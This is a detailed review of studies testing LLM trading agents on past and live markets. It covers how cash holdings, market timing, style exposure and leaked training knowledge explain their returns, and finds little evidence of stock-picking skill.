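The first part comes from holding cash and the second from having a different list of stocks than the fund. The remainder covers picks, timing, trading costs and interest. Applying this to the average of the 16 hidden-name runs in each period gives:

| Period | Agents minus fund | Cash | Stock list | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rally, 2026 | −6.6 points | −5.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
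| Bear market, 2022 | +14.6 points | +10.4 | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| Crash and rebound, 2020 | −8.4 points | −8.8 | +11.2 | −10.8 |

In 2022, cash accounted for 10.4 of the 14.6 points and the stock list for another 2.7. Part of the remaining 1.5 points was interest on the cash. An investor who put 44% into the listed stocks at the start of the year and made no further trades would have lost about 5.5%, not much more than the agents' average loss of 4.0%. Losing less than the market in 2022 is therefore not evidence that the agents picked better stocks.

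The remainder is large only in 2020. The stock list gave the agents a big advantage that year, but something they did erased almost all of it.

### Selling near the bottom of the 2020 crash

The agents sold during the crash and were slow to buy back in. When the market peaked on 19 February 2020, they had on average 69% of their money in stocks. By 23 March, when the market hit bottom, that share had dropped to 14%. Prices had regained most of their losses by the end of June, but the agents had raised the share to just 42%.

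Selling did reduce their losses at first. In Wang's comparison of agents with and without news, six runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 90% in stocks at the peak to 11% at the low. They lost 16.6% over those weeks, about half the fund's 33.7%. They then needed a 20% gain to return to their February value, while the fund needed 51%.

The fund rose 51% and reached a new high by August. If the agents had kept only 11% of their portfolios in stocks, a 51% rise would have added less than 6% to the portfolios' value. They bought back in late, and the six runs finished 2020 with an average gain of 7.9%, compared with 17.2% for the fund.

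Headlines don't seem to have caused the selling. Six matching runs without headlines cut their stocks from 95% to 8% of the portfolio over the same weeks and lost 15.9%. Both groups still received falling prices and the label for the state of the market. An agent that reacts to those will usually sell only after a fall has begun and buy only after a recovery has begun. This delay does little harm in a decline that lasts all year but a lot in a crash that reverses within weeks.

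### Picks no better than random ones

Comparing the agents with Wang's random portfolios, which hold the same amount of cash, removes this timing problem. The agents' portfolios ranked at the 48th percentile on average against random stocks from the same sectors, where picking without skill would average the 50th. Single decisions ranked at the 54th percentile when compared with the same decision for a random stock from the same sector on the same day.

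Both figures are consistent with chance. If the 91 runs were independent and the stock picks were no better than random, the average percentile would have a standard error of about 3 points. The runs overlap, so the true error is larger. When the random stocks could come from any sector, the portfolios ranked at the 55th percentile, so any skill at choosing sectors was also too small to detect.

The agents made 9,101 purchases and sales. Five trading days later, the stocks they bought were 0.18% ahead of the S&P 500 fund on average, and the stocks they sold were 0.32% ahead. After 20 days, the leads were almost identical at 1.01% and 0.94%. Survivorship in the stock list helped both groups, but the agents' choices of which stocks to buy and sell added nothing.

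All five models that traded regularly tended to choose stocks with good news. But the news headlines had almost no relation to the following week's returns, and removing them changed the agents' total return by an average of only −0.3 points (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7).

The factor regressions are consistent with this. Exposure to the market and to styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and no run had a significant alpha. For any single run this means little, because a year of data is enough to detect only a very large alpha. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to 0.1%), even though the favourable stock list should have raised it, so any skill these agents share probably adds almost nothing to returns.

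### Telling the agent to hold cash

In a second experiment, returns again depended heavily on cash holdings. Wang added rules to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt and let it trade a smaller list of nine stocks and index funds. The table shows how much each rule changed the return compared with the same agent without that rule.

| Rule in the prompt | 2022 | 2020 | Average of all three periods |
|---|---|---|---|
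| Always keep 30% in cash | +11.9 points | −21.4 points | −4.2 points |
| Always keep 50% in cash | +24.3 points | −24.8 points | +0.1 points |
| Four risk rules together | +12.6 points | −25.5 points | −7.5 points |

The four risk rules were to limit the size of each holding, hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, sell any stock that fell 8% below its purchase price, and favour stocks trading above their 200-day average. They had about the same effect as holding a fixed amount of cash. With only two runs per period, none of the three averages differs reliably from zero, but those for 2022 and 2020 have opposite signs, which fits the pattern of the main test.

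Permission to sell short worked the same way. In a separate study of three models, it raised returns by 9.0 points in 2022 but lowered them by 14.4 points in 2020, because the agents sold short after the crash had already happened. Testing such an agent only in 2022 would have made its risk control look excellent.

### Ten models in a rising Chinese market

Models don't always hold back, though. In KTD-Fin, the benchmark that hides company names and dates, Zhu and colleagues had ten models trade the shares in the CSI 300 index from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. The models started with 1 million yuan and could look up unlimited market data before placing each day's orders, but no news. The index gained 36.9% over the period, and five of the ten models beat it.

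The market, style and alpha columns below split each model's return using the daily attribution method described earlier. They are totals for the whole period, in percentage points. Turnover is annual and is given as a multiple of the portfolio's value.

| Model | Total return | Market | Style | Selection alpha | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | 32 |
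| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | 14 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | 32 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 | 44 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 | 100 |
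| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | 85 |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 had an alpha above zero, and 0.2 points over 27 months is too small to count as skill. The paper gives no margins of error for the alphas. The three parts of the attribution also don't add up to the total return, partly because they leave out compounding. For GPT-5.5 the difference is 24 points, more than compounding can explain. One unusual run may be responsible, because the total returns are medians over several runs while the attribution uses averages. GPT-5.5's alpha is therefore quite uncertain.

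All ten models gained from the market and from their style exposures, so neither can explain why some did so badly. The four models with the worst alphas were also the four that traded most. The paper doesn't establish whether frequent trading caused the poor results or both came from chasing short-lived price moves.

The LLM agents tended to pick volatile stocks that had recently risen. Zhu and colleagues compared them with 18 conventional machine-learning models, which were trained on Chinese market data up to 2022 and tended to pick calmer stocks. Fourteen of these beat the index. Their largest falls from a peak ranged from 7% to 22%, compared with 16% to 50% for the LLM agents. The conventional models had one advantage, which is that they were trained for this task. Their results may also come largely from investment style, because the paper reports no alpha for them.

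KTD-Fin also includes ten windows of about two months, each labelled by regime, from a steady 6.5% fall to a sudden 24.3% rise. The paper reports only medians over all ten windows, without separate results for rising and falling ones. With names and dates hidden, GPT-5.5, Doubao-Seed-2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 and Step-3.5-Flash had median returns between −1.4% and −4.1%, while the index's median was almost zero. Three of these four models beat the index comfortably over the full 27 months, so their gains may have come mostly from a few strong rallies.

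### Why the tests disagree about falling markets

In bear-market tests, FINSABER's systems took too much risk, while the agents in rta-bench-1 lost less than the market. These results conflict partly because of how market periods are labeled. The S&P 500 fund lost 18.6% in 2022 and gained 17.2% in 2020, so Li and colleagues' rule, applied to those figures, would class both as sideways years. It would miss the 2020 crash completely because the market rebounded before the year ended.

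The tasks also differ. FinMem and FinAgent traded one stock at a time, and a single stock can fall much further than the market. The agents in rta-bench-1 could spread their money over ten stocks, used newer models, and received a label that warned them when the market looked dangerous. These two tests cannot show which of these differences made the rta-bench-1 agents more cautious.

KTD-Fin doesn't cover a long bear market, so it can't settle the question. For most of its ten models, the market's contribution to returns was close to the index's own gain, which suggests that agents can stay heavily invested while the market rises. Excessive caution may therefore depend on the prompt and the data rather than a general trait of language models. None of the three tests found convincing alpha from stock-picking.

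A fully invested sector portfolio can't move into cash. In a slow decline like that of 2022, it would have fallen with its sector, however good its picks. Its benchmark is also fully invested, so comparing the two removes the effect of holding cash, which dominates the results of trading agents. The sector study's losses in the spring of 2025 therefore can't have come from selling at the wrong time.

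### JPMorgan's agents and the 60/40 portfolio

The most favourable long backtest comes from JPMorgan. On 9 July 2026, a team led by the strategist Thomas Salopek reported that eight AI agents had all beaten the bank's own rules-based model and a 60/40 portfolio (60% stocks, 40% bonds), according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026).

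These agents divide money between asset classes rather than picking stocks. eMarketer's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* describes how they first use models from OpenAI and Anthropic to sort the economy into regimes such as stagflation, when growth is weak and inflation is high. 中财网's *摩根大通AI代理回测跑赢60/40组合* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that they hold more stocks when growth is strong and more bonds when conditions worsen, and that all eight beat the 60/40 portfolio after adjusting for risk. Some of them may therefore have earned a lower return than that portfolio, with less volatility.

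According to another Chinese report, 李's *AI基金经理更厉害？*, the best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 portfolio over the past twenty years and was less volatile. These agents seem to have adjusted their risk at useful times, which the stock-trading agents of 2020 could not do. But those twenty years include the crises of 2008 and 2020, and current models were trained on a great deal of text about both. Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, reports that the researchers couldn't rule out that the agents had in effect cheated. The strategists warned against treating the simulations as proof that AI can consistently beat the market.

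Even without leaked knowledge, a lead of 0.7 points a year could easily be luck. It would reach a t-statistic of 2 in twenty years only if the agent's tracking error against the 60/40 portfolio were at most $0.7 \times \sqrt{20}/2$, or about 1.6% a year. If the gap between stock and bond returns has a volatility of 16% a year, an agent would reach that limit by typically moving a tenth of its money between the two. An agent that made larger moves would need a larger lead or a longer test.

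## Tests on dates after the model was trained

Tests that use only dates after a model's training data ends avoid the leaked knowledge that may have helped JPMorgan's agents. Researchers either replay market data from after the cutoff or record the model's picks before the outcome occurs.

### Replaying the market or recording picks in advance

A replay is quick, and other researchers can repeat it. But whoever sets it up already knows how the market did, and may unintentionally choose stocks, dates or prompts that suit the result. A replay also depends on knowing where the training data ends. HindsightBench, an audit that Ren and colleagues cite, found that the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months before the stated cutoff. This error is harmless, because a test that starts at the stated cutoff only starts later than necessary. But the audit covered only six models of that generation,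 and others could know about events after their stated cutoff.

The same survey cites Profit Mirage, a study in which the Sharpe ratios of LLM trading agents fell by 51% to 62% after the models' training cutoff. A harder market could explain part of that fall, but the fall is large enough to cast doubt on any result from before a model's cutoff.

When testers record picks before the outcomes are known, they don't need to know the model's exact training cutoff. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage portfolios, began its live rounds on 15 June 2026 with models released earlier that year. A model can't have trained on events after its release unless the provider later updates it under the same name. A live test can also let the model search the web, whereas a search during a replay of past dates could reveal the outcome.

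However, nobody can rerun a live test. One of the models in CLQT got stuck in an endless chain of reasoning and ran its final round with reasoning switched off. Recording picks also doesn't prevent selective publication, since a team whose model is ahead has more reason to write a paper.

### A lead that mostly reflected style

For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several chatbots every day for the kind of advice an ordinary investor might want. A summary on the website Altiorem lists ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. From 22 August 2025, the researchers used one set of prompts to ask for a portfolio that would beat a market index over a year. In another set, which began with ChatGPT 5.0 on 23 September, they asked the model to manage an existing portfolio.

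ChatGPT 5.0's portfolios typically held about 20 stocks, with 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia, while Gemini's held a median of 4.5 stocks. Semiconductor companies made up 41% of the portfolios on average. The companies chosen had almost ten times as much news coverage as the average company. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) quotes the researchers as calling the ability to attract attention "a major driver" of the recommendations. Romanko and colleagues had suspected the same of GPT-4 in 2023.

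Over six months, the portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.75 percentage points, a statistically significant lead. To see whether it came from picking good stocks, Carlin and colleagues compared each stock with a portfolio of similar companies. The companies were matched on size, on the previous year's return, and on the ratio of accounting value to market value, which is low for fast-growing companies. With $r_{b(i)}$ for the return of the companies matched to stock $i$, the adjusted return is

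$$\sum_i w_i \left(r_i - r_{b(i)}\right)$$

This reduced the lead to 0.64 points, which was no longer significant. Carlin and colleagues conclude that neither the buy-and-hold nor the actively managed portfolios earned significant abnormal returns.

The portfolios' high beta alone could have produced the original lead. Without a limit on risk, their average beta was 1.6, so a portfolio with no alpha would beat the index by 0.6 points for every point the index earned above the risk-free rate. An index return of 2.9 points above that rate would account for the full 1.75-point lead. On 2 January 2026, the researchers added a prompt with a target beta of 0.9 to 1.1, and the models kept choosing portfolios near the top of that range.

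The six-month returns also overlap heavily. The first recommendations date from late August 2025 and the paper came out in May 2026, so every completed six-month period includes the weeks from mid-November to late February. The researchers used standard errors that allow for overlap, but the data still cover only one stretch of the market, so the test could easily have missed a small amount of skill.

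Much of this behaviour does not show up in the sector study because its rules prevented a model from putting 41% of a Utilities portfolio into chipmakers. The model could still select the utilities that appear most often in the news.

### A favourable result from daily picks

Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, reached the opposite conclusion, also using picks recorded in advance. From April 2025 to January 2026, they had the latest version of a leading US chatbot, which they don't name, search the web overnight and score every stock in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. Their portfolio consisted of the 20 highest-scoring stocks, weighted by market value, bought at the next morning's opening price and updated a day later. It gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index.

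The size of the risk-adjusted gain is unclear, because the paper's text and tables disagree:

| | In the text | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha per day | 0.184% | 0.334% |
| Annualised Sharpe ratio | 2.43 | 3.23 |

The tables also give an average return of 0.370% a day above the risk-free rate over 158 days, which would compound to more than 70% instead of 50%. The two sets of numbers probably come from different versions of the data.

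Even the lower alpha may be too high. Chen and Pu estimate a market beta of only about 0.3, which is surprisingly low for a portfolio of large, fast-growing companies. They measured the portfolio's returns from open to open, but the standard market and style factors are measured from close to close. If they used the standard factors, the mismatch would lower the estimated beta and count part of the market's rise as alpha. The index rose by roughly 0.1% a day above the risk-free rate. If the true beta was 1, correcting the estimate would remove about 0.07 points a day, more than a third of the lower alpha.

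Trading costs would take more of the alpha. On an average day, 57% of the stocks in the portfolio were new. Selling and buying that share of the money at Wang's five basis points per trade would cost about 5.7 basis points a day, nearly a third of the lower alpha. Chen and Pu estimate the cost at less than a tenth, based on the narrow gap between buying and selling prices for these stocks.

Across all the stocks, the scores had almost no correlation with the next day's returns. Only the top-ranked stocks did unusually well, and the lowest-ranked didn't do significantly worse than expected. Chen and Pu suggest that this is because good news is clear, while companies obscure bad news. A few very large companies may also have driven the result. With market-value weights, a company the size of Nvidia can outweigh the other 19 stocks combined, and the researchers broke ties in favour of larger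 companies. Weighting the same 20 stocks equally would help show whether the scores identified many winners or a few very large ones.

### Live arenas and their changing rankings

In live arenas, several models trade the same assets at the same time. Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, ran 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model received prices and news and divided its money among 15 large US stocks and cash. Nine of the twelve models in the sector study took part, so this is a live test of mostly the same models on later dates:

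| Model | Return | Annualised Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +6.3% | 2.64 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | +5.3% | 2.19 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | +3.9% | 1.72 | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +3.6% | 1.45 | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | +3.6% | 1.39 | 2.4% |
| Grok 3 | +3.2% | 1.26 | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.5% | 0.72 | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.1% | 0.78 | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.0% | 0.61 | 2.9% |

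All 21 models made money, but anyone holding these stocks through a rising market would have too, so the profits alone aren't evidence of skill. A fair benchmark would be the same 15 stocks held in equal amounts.

The period included a rally in technology stocks in late August and a sharp drop on 10 October, when Nvidia and Amazon each fell by more than 4%. The models' average cash holding fell from 17% to 7.5% during the rally and rose after the drop. The agents in the replayed crash of 2020 also cut their risk after prices fell, though the moves in this later period were much smaller.

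To test whether the agents were guessing, Yu and colleagues replaced each day's portfolio with the one from several days earlier. If a model responds usefully to fresh information, old portfolios should do worse. In prediction markets, where the same models bet on events, delays lowered returns by about two percentage points. In stocks, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03 points. The researchers conclude that the agents don't act randomly, but the stock results are little evidence that the agents' latest decisions were better than those from two days before.

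Models with greater general ability didn't earn higher stock returns either. The rank correlation between a model's stock return and its score on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, was 0.05. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning had no clear advantage, and Yu and colleagues cite the same finding from StockBench, a test on past data. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an arena with hourly trading that opened on 19 November 2025. It likewise concludes that being able to explain finance doesn't guarantee profitable trading.

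Newer models have produced equally unstable rankings. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 17 US stocks and six cryptocurrencies from 13 April to 13 May 2026. In the part of the test that gave models a large set of tools, it ranked four of them every day by their return so far. The six possible pairs of models swapped places 21 times in total, an average of 3.5 times per pair in a month. Stopping the test a few days earlier or later could have produced a different winner.

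Models with similar returns could also differ in how well they followed rules. In another part, which imposed trading rules, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both gained about 5.7%, but GPT-5.4 passed the checks on mandatory rules 68% of the time, compared with 88% for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 often exceeded the limit on how much money it could put in one asset, in many cases because it miscalculated its holdings after a trade.

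The software around a model also affects its results. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that in two months of live trading, switching the agent's design changed results more than switching the model inside it. In LiveMACE, splitting the work among several specialised agents raised three models' returns by 2.5 to 3.7 points and lowered Qwen3-Max's by 4.4. An arena's ranking therefore applies to particular combinations of model and software, and may not hold when someone simply asks a chatbot for 20 stocks.

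### News, momentum and concentration

The replay in *ChatGPT in Systematic Investing* (Anic, Barbon and colleagues, 2025) uses the model for a narrower task. The baseline is a momentum strategy that each month buys the 20% of S&P 500 stocks with the highest returns over the past year, excluding the latest month. GPT-4o mini then reads the last day's news about each of these roughly 100 stocks and estimates the probability that the stock's rise will continue. The enhanced portfolio keeps the 50 stocks with the highest probabilities.

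The researchers also adjust the weights by rescaling each probability to a score $s_i$ between −1 and 1 and multiplying the stock's market-value weight by $5^{s_i}$. A probability of 90% gives a score of 0.8 and multiplies the weight by 3.6, while 30% gives −0.4 and multiplies it by 0.53. The researchers then rescale all the weights to add up to 100%, with a limit of 15% per stock.

Anic and colleagues compared 512 combinations of settings on data from October 2019 to December 2023 and kept the best one for the final test. That test ran from January 2024 to March 2025, after the model's October 2023 cutoff, and charged two basis points for trading:

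| January 2024 to March 2025 | Momentum alone | With news scores |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised return | 24% | 30% |
| Volatility | 24% | 22% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| Largest fall from a peak | 19% | 17% |
| Turnover | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Higher trading costs wouldn't erase this lead. If the turnover figures are monthly, the extra trading would lower annual returns by less than 0.1 percentage points at a cost of two basis points, and by about 0.4 points at ten.

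Chance is a bigger concern. If the two portfolios' daily returns had a correlation of 0.95, the difference of 0.27 between their Sharpe ratios would be about one standard error. Anic and colleagues report an alpha of 3.26% a year over the baseline, significant only at the 10% level. Even that figure may not describe the test period. Rearranging the earlier formula linking alpha to the Sharpe ratio gives

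$$\alpha = \sigma_p (S_p - \rho S_b) \ge \sigma_p (S_p - S_b)$$

The right-hand side is 0.22 × 0.27, or 5.9%, for the test period and 0.24 × 0.12, or 2.9%, for the full sample, which includes the years used to choose the settings. The reported 3.26% is too low for the test period but fits the full sample.

It is also unclear whether the gain came from choosing better stocks or from holding fewer of them. The enhanced portfolio held half as many stocks as the baseline, and its Sharpe ratio was highest, at about 1.3, when it held only 25. But the portfolio also improved substantially when the researchers kept all 100 or so candidates and used the scores only to change the weights, so holding fewer stocks can't be the whole explanation.

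The weights can still concentrate the portfolio. A stock with no news gets a neutral score, so only companies in the news can get a higher multiplier, and large companies are in the news most often. If most of that news is favourable, the method moves money towards large companies whose shares are already rising. That would have raised returns in 2024, when most stocks trailed the index. The researchers could check this by shuffling the scores among companies of similar size and news coverage, then rebuilding the portfolio many times. If the real scores beat nearly all the shuffled ones, the model's reading of the news improved returns beyond the effect of size and coverage.

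### Reasoning errors and human correction

Returns alone don't show whether a model used correct figures. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), two researchers at Spain's securities regulator, also checked the models' reasoning. They had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity, all with web search, score the 35 stocks in Spain's Ibex 35 index each month from April 2025 to January 2026.

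The errors included:

- using the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, for the travel technology firm Amadeus IT Group
- combining 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price
- treating a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign, when the instructions treated it as a sign of good value
- calculating a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct answer was 0.56
- giving every bank the same default score of 0.85
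- admitting an error and then continuing to use the wrong number

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give no error rates, because the rates depend heavily on the prompt and the model. They report that errors became less common over the ten months but persisted into January 2026. The answers read fluently even when the numbers were wrong, so an investor without financial training could easily miss the mistakes.

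The study compared three ways of prompting four chatbots to score stocks. The simple prompt asked only for scores. The structured prompt specified the weights of twelve measures to use, such as price relative to earnings and recent price gains. In the third version, a person reviewed the answers to the structured prompt and had the model correct its mistakes. Each portfolio bought the five highest-scoring stocks and sold the five lowest-scoring ones short. The table shows average results across the four chatbots.

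| Prompt | Monthly excess return | Monthly information ratio | Stocks classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.35% | 0.06 | 55.4% |
| Structured | 2.24% | 0.58 | 57.9% |
| Structured, with human correction | 3.04% | 0.68 | 57.1% |

Human correction raised returns but not accuracy, which measures how often the model correctly predicted whether a stock would beat the index. The higher returns must therefore have come from the few stocks at the top and bottom of the rankings, where luck has a large effect.

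Timing may also have helped the corrected scores. The researchers ran the first two kinds of prompt on the first trading day of the month, but corrections could continue after that day. Although the researchers allowed only information from before the month began, a reviewer who had seen the first days' prices might still have looked harder for errors in some scores than in others. The corrected scores are therefore not strictly a forward test.

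The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. Perplexity's structured portfolio had a monthly information ratio of 0.70, which over ten months gives a t-statistic of 0.70 × √10 = 2.2, just below the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5% level with ten observations. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk report 3.1, but they use a correction for correlation between months that is unreliable in so small a sample. The index is also an awkward benchmark because it is fully exposed to the market's movement, while the portfolio cancels much of that movement by buying five stocks and shorting five others.

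The structured prompt also supplies a stock-picking formula, and correcting the arithmetic brings the answer closer to a spreadsheet's. The returns may show that this formula worked in Spain during those ten months. Applying the same twelve measures to verified data in a spreadsheet would show what the chatbots added.

### Which models the results cover

These tests cover several generations of models, from GPT-4o mini to models released in the first half of 2026:

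| Test | Dates | Models | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anic and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2025 | GPT-4o mini | Replay after cutoff |
| Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk | April 2025 to January 2026 | Four chatbots, updated during the test | Recorded in advance, except for human corrections |
| Chen and Pu | April 2025 to January 2026 | One unnamed chatbot, always the latest version | Recorded in advance |
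| Yu and colleagues | August to October 2025 | 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Live |
| Carlin and colleagues | From August 2025 | Five models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Recorded in advance |
| Zhao and colleagues | April to May 2026 | Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Live |
| *CLQT* | From June 2026 | Models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | Live |

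Models released in the second half of 2026 have short track records. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as September 2026 releases, with training cutoffs in April and June respectively. By early December 2026, a replay of dates after the cutoff could cover about seven months for GPT-6 Astra and five for Claude Opus 5.5. A record of picks made since their release could cover three months at most.

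*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, but on older data. Nine models wrote code for choosing Chinese stocks, received feedback on how it performed in 2022 and 2023, and then each settled on one strategy for 2024. The researchers withheld the 2024 results during development, but GPT-6 Astra's training data runs well past that year, so any memory of 2024 should have helped it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but none of the nine models beat an equal-weighted portfolio of the market.

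## Differences between sectors and what they say about reliability

Most tests on later dates report one result per model for a whole market, so an investor who wants utility stocks can't see how well the model picks them. The sector study by Voronina and colleagues is the one that breaks performance down by sector, and it found that results clustered by sector more than by model. On cumulative return, Industrials and Consumer Staples were weak in the first quarter of 2025, and Consumer Discretionary, Consumer Staples, Communication Services and Utilities were weak in the second. Energy, Financials and Information Technology held up in both quarters.

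Some of this clustering was inevitable because the models had so few companies to choose from in Energy and Communication Services that their portfolios had to rise and fall more or less together. Industrials is more informative, because it has enough companies for three portfolios with no stock in common, yet most models failed there in the same quarter. The models may tend to pick the same kinds of company. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* found that chatbots' recommendations leaned towards large companies, recent winners and companies with a low accounting value relative to their market price.

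Consumer Staples was the only sector that was weak in both quarters. Of the five sector funds compared earlier, its fund was also the only one that lost ground in the first quarter by limiting its largest holdings. The models' portfolios may have trailed that quarter because they spread money more evenly across stocks than the index did, rather than because they held poor stocks.

### Diagnostics that did not explain the results

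Voronina and colleagues looked for portfolio properties that might separate the weak sectors from the strong ones. Two of these are measures of how many independent sources of risk a portfolio has. Both are calculated from principal components, which are combinations of stocks whose movements are uncorrelated. In a sector portfolio, the first component usually represents the sector as a whole, and later ones represent groups of companies within it.

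Let $p_k$ be component $k$'s share of the stocks' total variance, from largest to smallest. The first diagnostic counts how many components it takes to reach 95% of the variance. The second, the effective rank, uses all the shares:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

If five stocks have components with shares of 70%, 15%, 8%, 4% and 3%, the first three add up to 93%, so it takes four to reach 95%. The effective rank is 2.6. It would be 5 if all the shares were equal and 1 if a single component accounted for everything.

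The table shows component counts and several other diagnostics for the two sectors that were weak in the first quarter and the three that were strong throughout. All figures except the component counts are averages over the twelve models.

| Diagnostic | Consumer Staples | Industrials | Energy | Financials | Information Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components needed for 95% of variance | 9–11 | 11–12 | about 10 | 10–11 | 11–12 |
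| Candidate stocks named | 35 | 46 | 37 | 45 | 47 |
| Candidates from outside the sector index | 2.0 | 4.2 | 15.8 | 4.3 | 11.5 |
| Standard deviation of a stock's weight between answers, in points | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The component counts overlap almost completely. Voronina and colleagues report the same for the effective rank, though they don't give its values. This is unsurprising, since both numbers describe how a portfolio's risk is spread, and there is no obvious reason that this should determine whether the portfolio beats its index.

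The number of wrong names was meant to measure how well a model knows a sector, but it may not, because a model can be wrong about which oil companies belong to the S&P 500 and still know the industry well. The models gave the fewest wrong names in Consumer Staples and the most in Energy, the reverse of what we would expect if the count measured knowledge.

Sectors with more stable weights didn't have better results either. The models' weights were most consistent in Industrials, followed by Utilities and Consumer Staples, but results in all three sectors were weak in at least one quarter. The weights were least consistent in Energy.

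Voronina and colleagues also considered whether the models lost in some sectors because those sectors' indexes did especially well. They rejected this explanation because the weak sectors weren't the top performers. In the second quarter, however, three of the four weak sectors had an index in the upper half of the ranking. Four sectors picked at random would rank at least that high about 12% of the time, so the explanation has a little support.

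None of these negative findings is strong. With eleven sectors, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderately important cause could easily go unnoticed.

### Concentration, and distance from the index

The study measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is 1 divided by the effective number of stocks, so twenty equal holdings give 0.05. The models' own Consumer Staples portfolios ranged from 0.057 for o4-mini (about 18 effective stocks) to 0.080 for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 12). The optimiser's bounds allow an HHI of at most 0.074, so Claude Sonnet 4's portfolio was more concentrated than any optimised portfolio could be.

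Almost all the models trailed the Consumer Staples index. Voronina and colleagues found that portfolio concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), was similar in strong and weak sectors, and concluded that diversification doesn't explain the differences in performance between them.

The HHI may be the wrong measure for this question, because it ignores the benchmark. A portfolio beats or trails an index only because its weights differ from the index's. Fund analysts measure this difference with active share, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. In the three-stock example, the model held 20%, 30% and 50% and the index held 60%, 30% and 10%, so the active share is (40 + 0 + 40)/2 = 40%.

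An Information Technology portfolio of twenty equal holdings that includes Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia has the lowest possible HHI for twenty stocks, so it looks cautious. But it has 15% in those three companies, compared with about 59% for the index, so its active share is at least 44%. The study could easily add active share, which requires only the models' portfolio weights and the companies' market values.

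### Testing the link with relative volatility

The one positive finding was that portfolios in weak sectors tended to be less volatile than their indexes. Voronina and colleagues describe the correlation as significant but give no coefficient or p-value, though their published volatilities allow a rough test.

In a ranking of all 22 combinations of sector and quarter by relative volatility, averaged over the models, the six weak ones take the third to eighth lowest places. The two lowest are the exceptions noted earlier, Consumer Discretionary and Communication Services in the first quarter, with ratios from 0.55 to 0.71. If the 22 results were independent and volatility didn't matter, the six weak combinations would rank this low only 0.3% of the time. The researchers tried ten explanations, and the chance that at least one of them would do this well by luck is about 3%.

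The 22 results are weaker evidence than they appear because they aren't independent. The portfolios held the same stocks in both quarters, so a sector with a low ratio in one quarter usually had a low ratio in the next. The rank correlation between the sectors' ratios in the two quarters is 0.90, excluding Utilities.

Counting each sector once is fairer. Five of the eleven sectors were weak at least once, and over both quarters these five had the four lowest average ratios and the single highest one. A random set of five would rank at least as low overall about 6% of the time. With ten independent explanations, the chance that at least one would fit this well by luck is about 48%.

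Weight stability, which the researchers discarded, does equally well on the same test, though few people would conclude that the models failed because their weights were too stable. When the sectors are ranked from most to least stable weights, the five weak ones come first, second, third, fifth and tenth. These places add up to 21, as they do in the other ranking, so the probability is the same.

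The size of the effect is a further problem. If a portfolio moves closely with its index, its beta is about equal to its relative volatility. Ignoring the risk-free rate, the lead it should have from its risk level alone is then

$$(\beta - 1) \times \text{index gain}$$

| Sector and quarter | Average index level | Relative volatility | Lead expected from risk alone | Study's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
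| Industrials, first | +2.9% | 0.86 | −0.4 points | Weak |
| Consumer Staples, first | +3.2% | 0.90 | −0.3 points | Weak |
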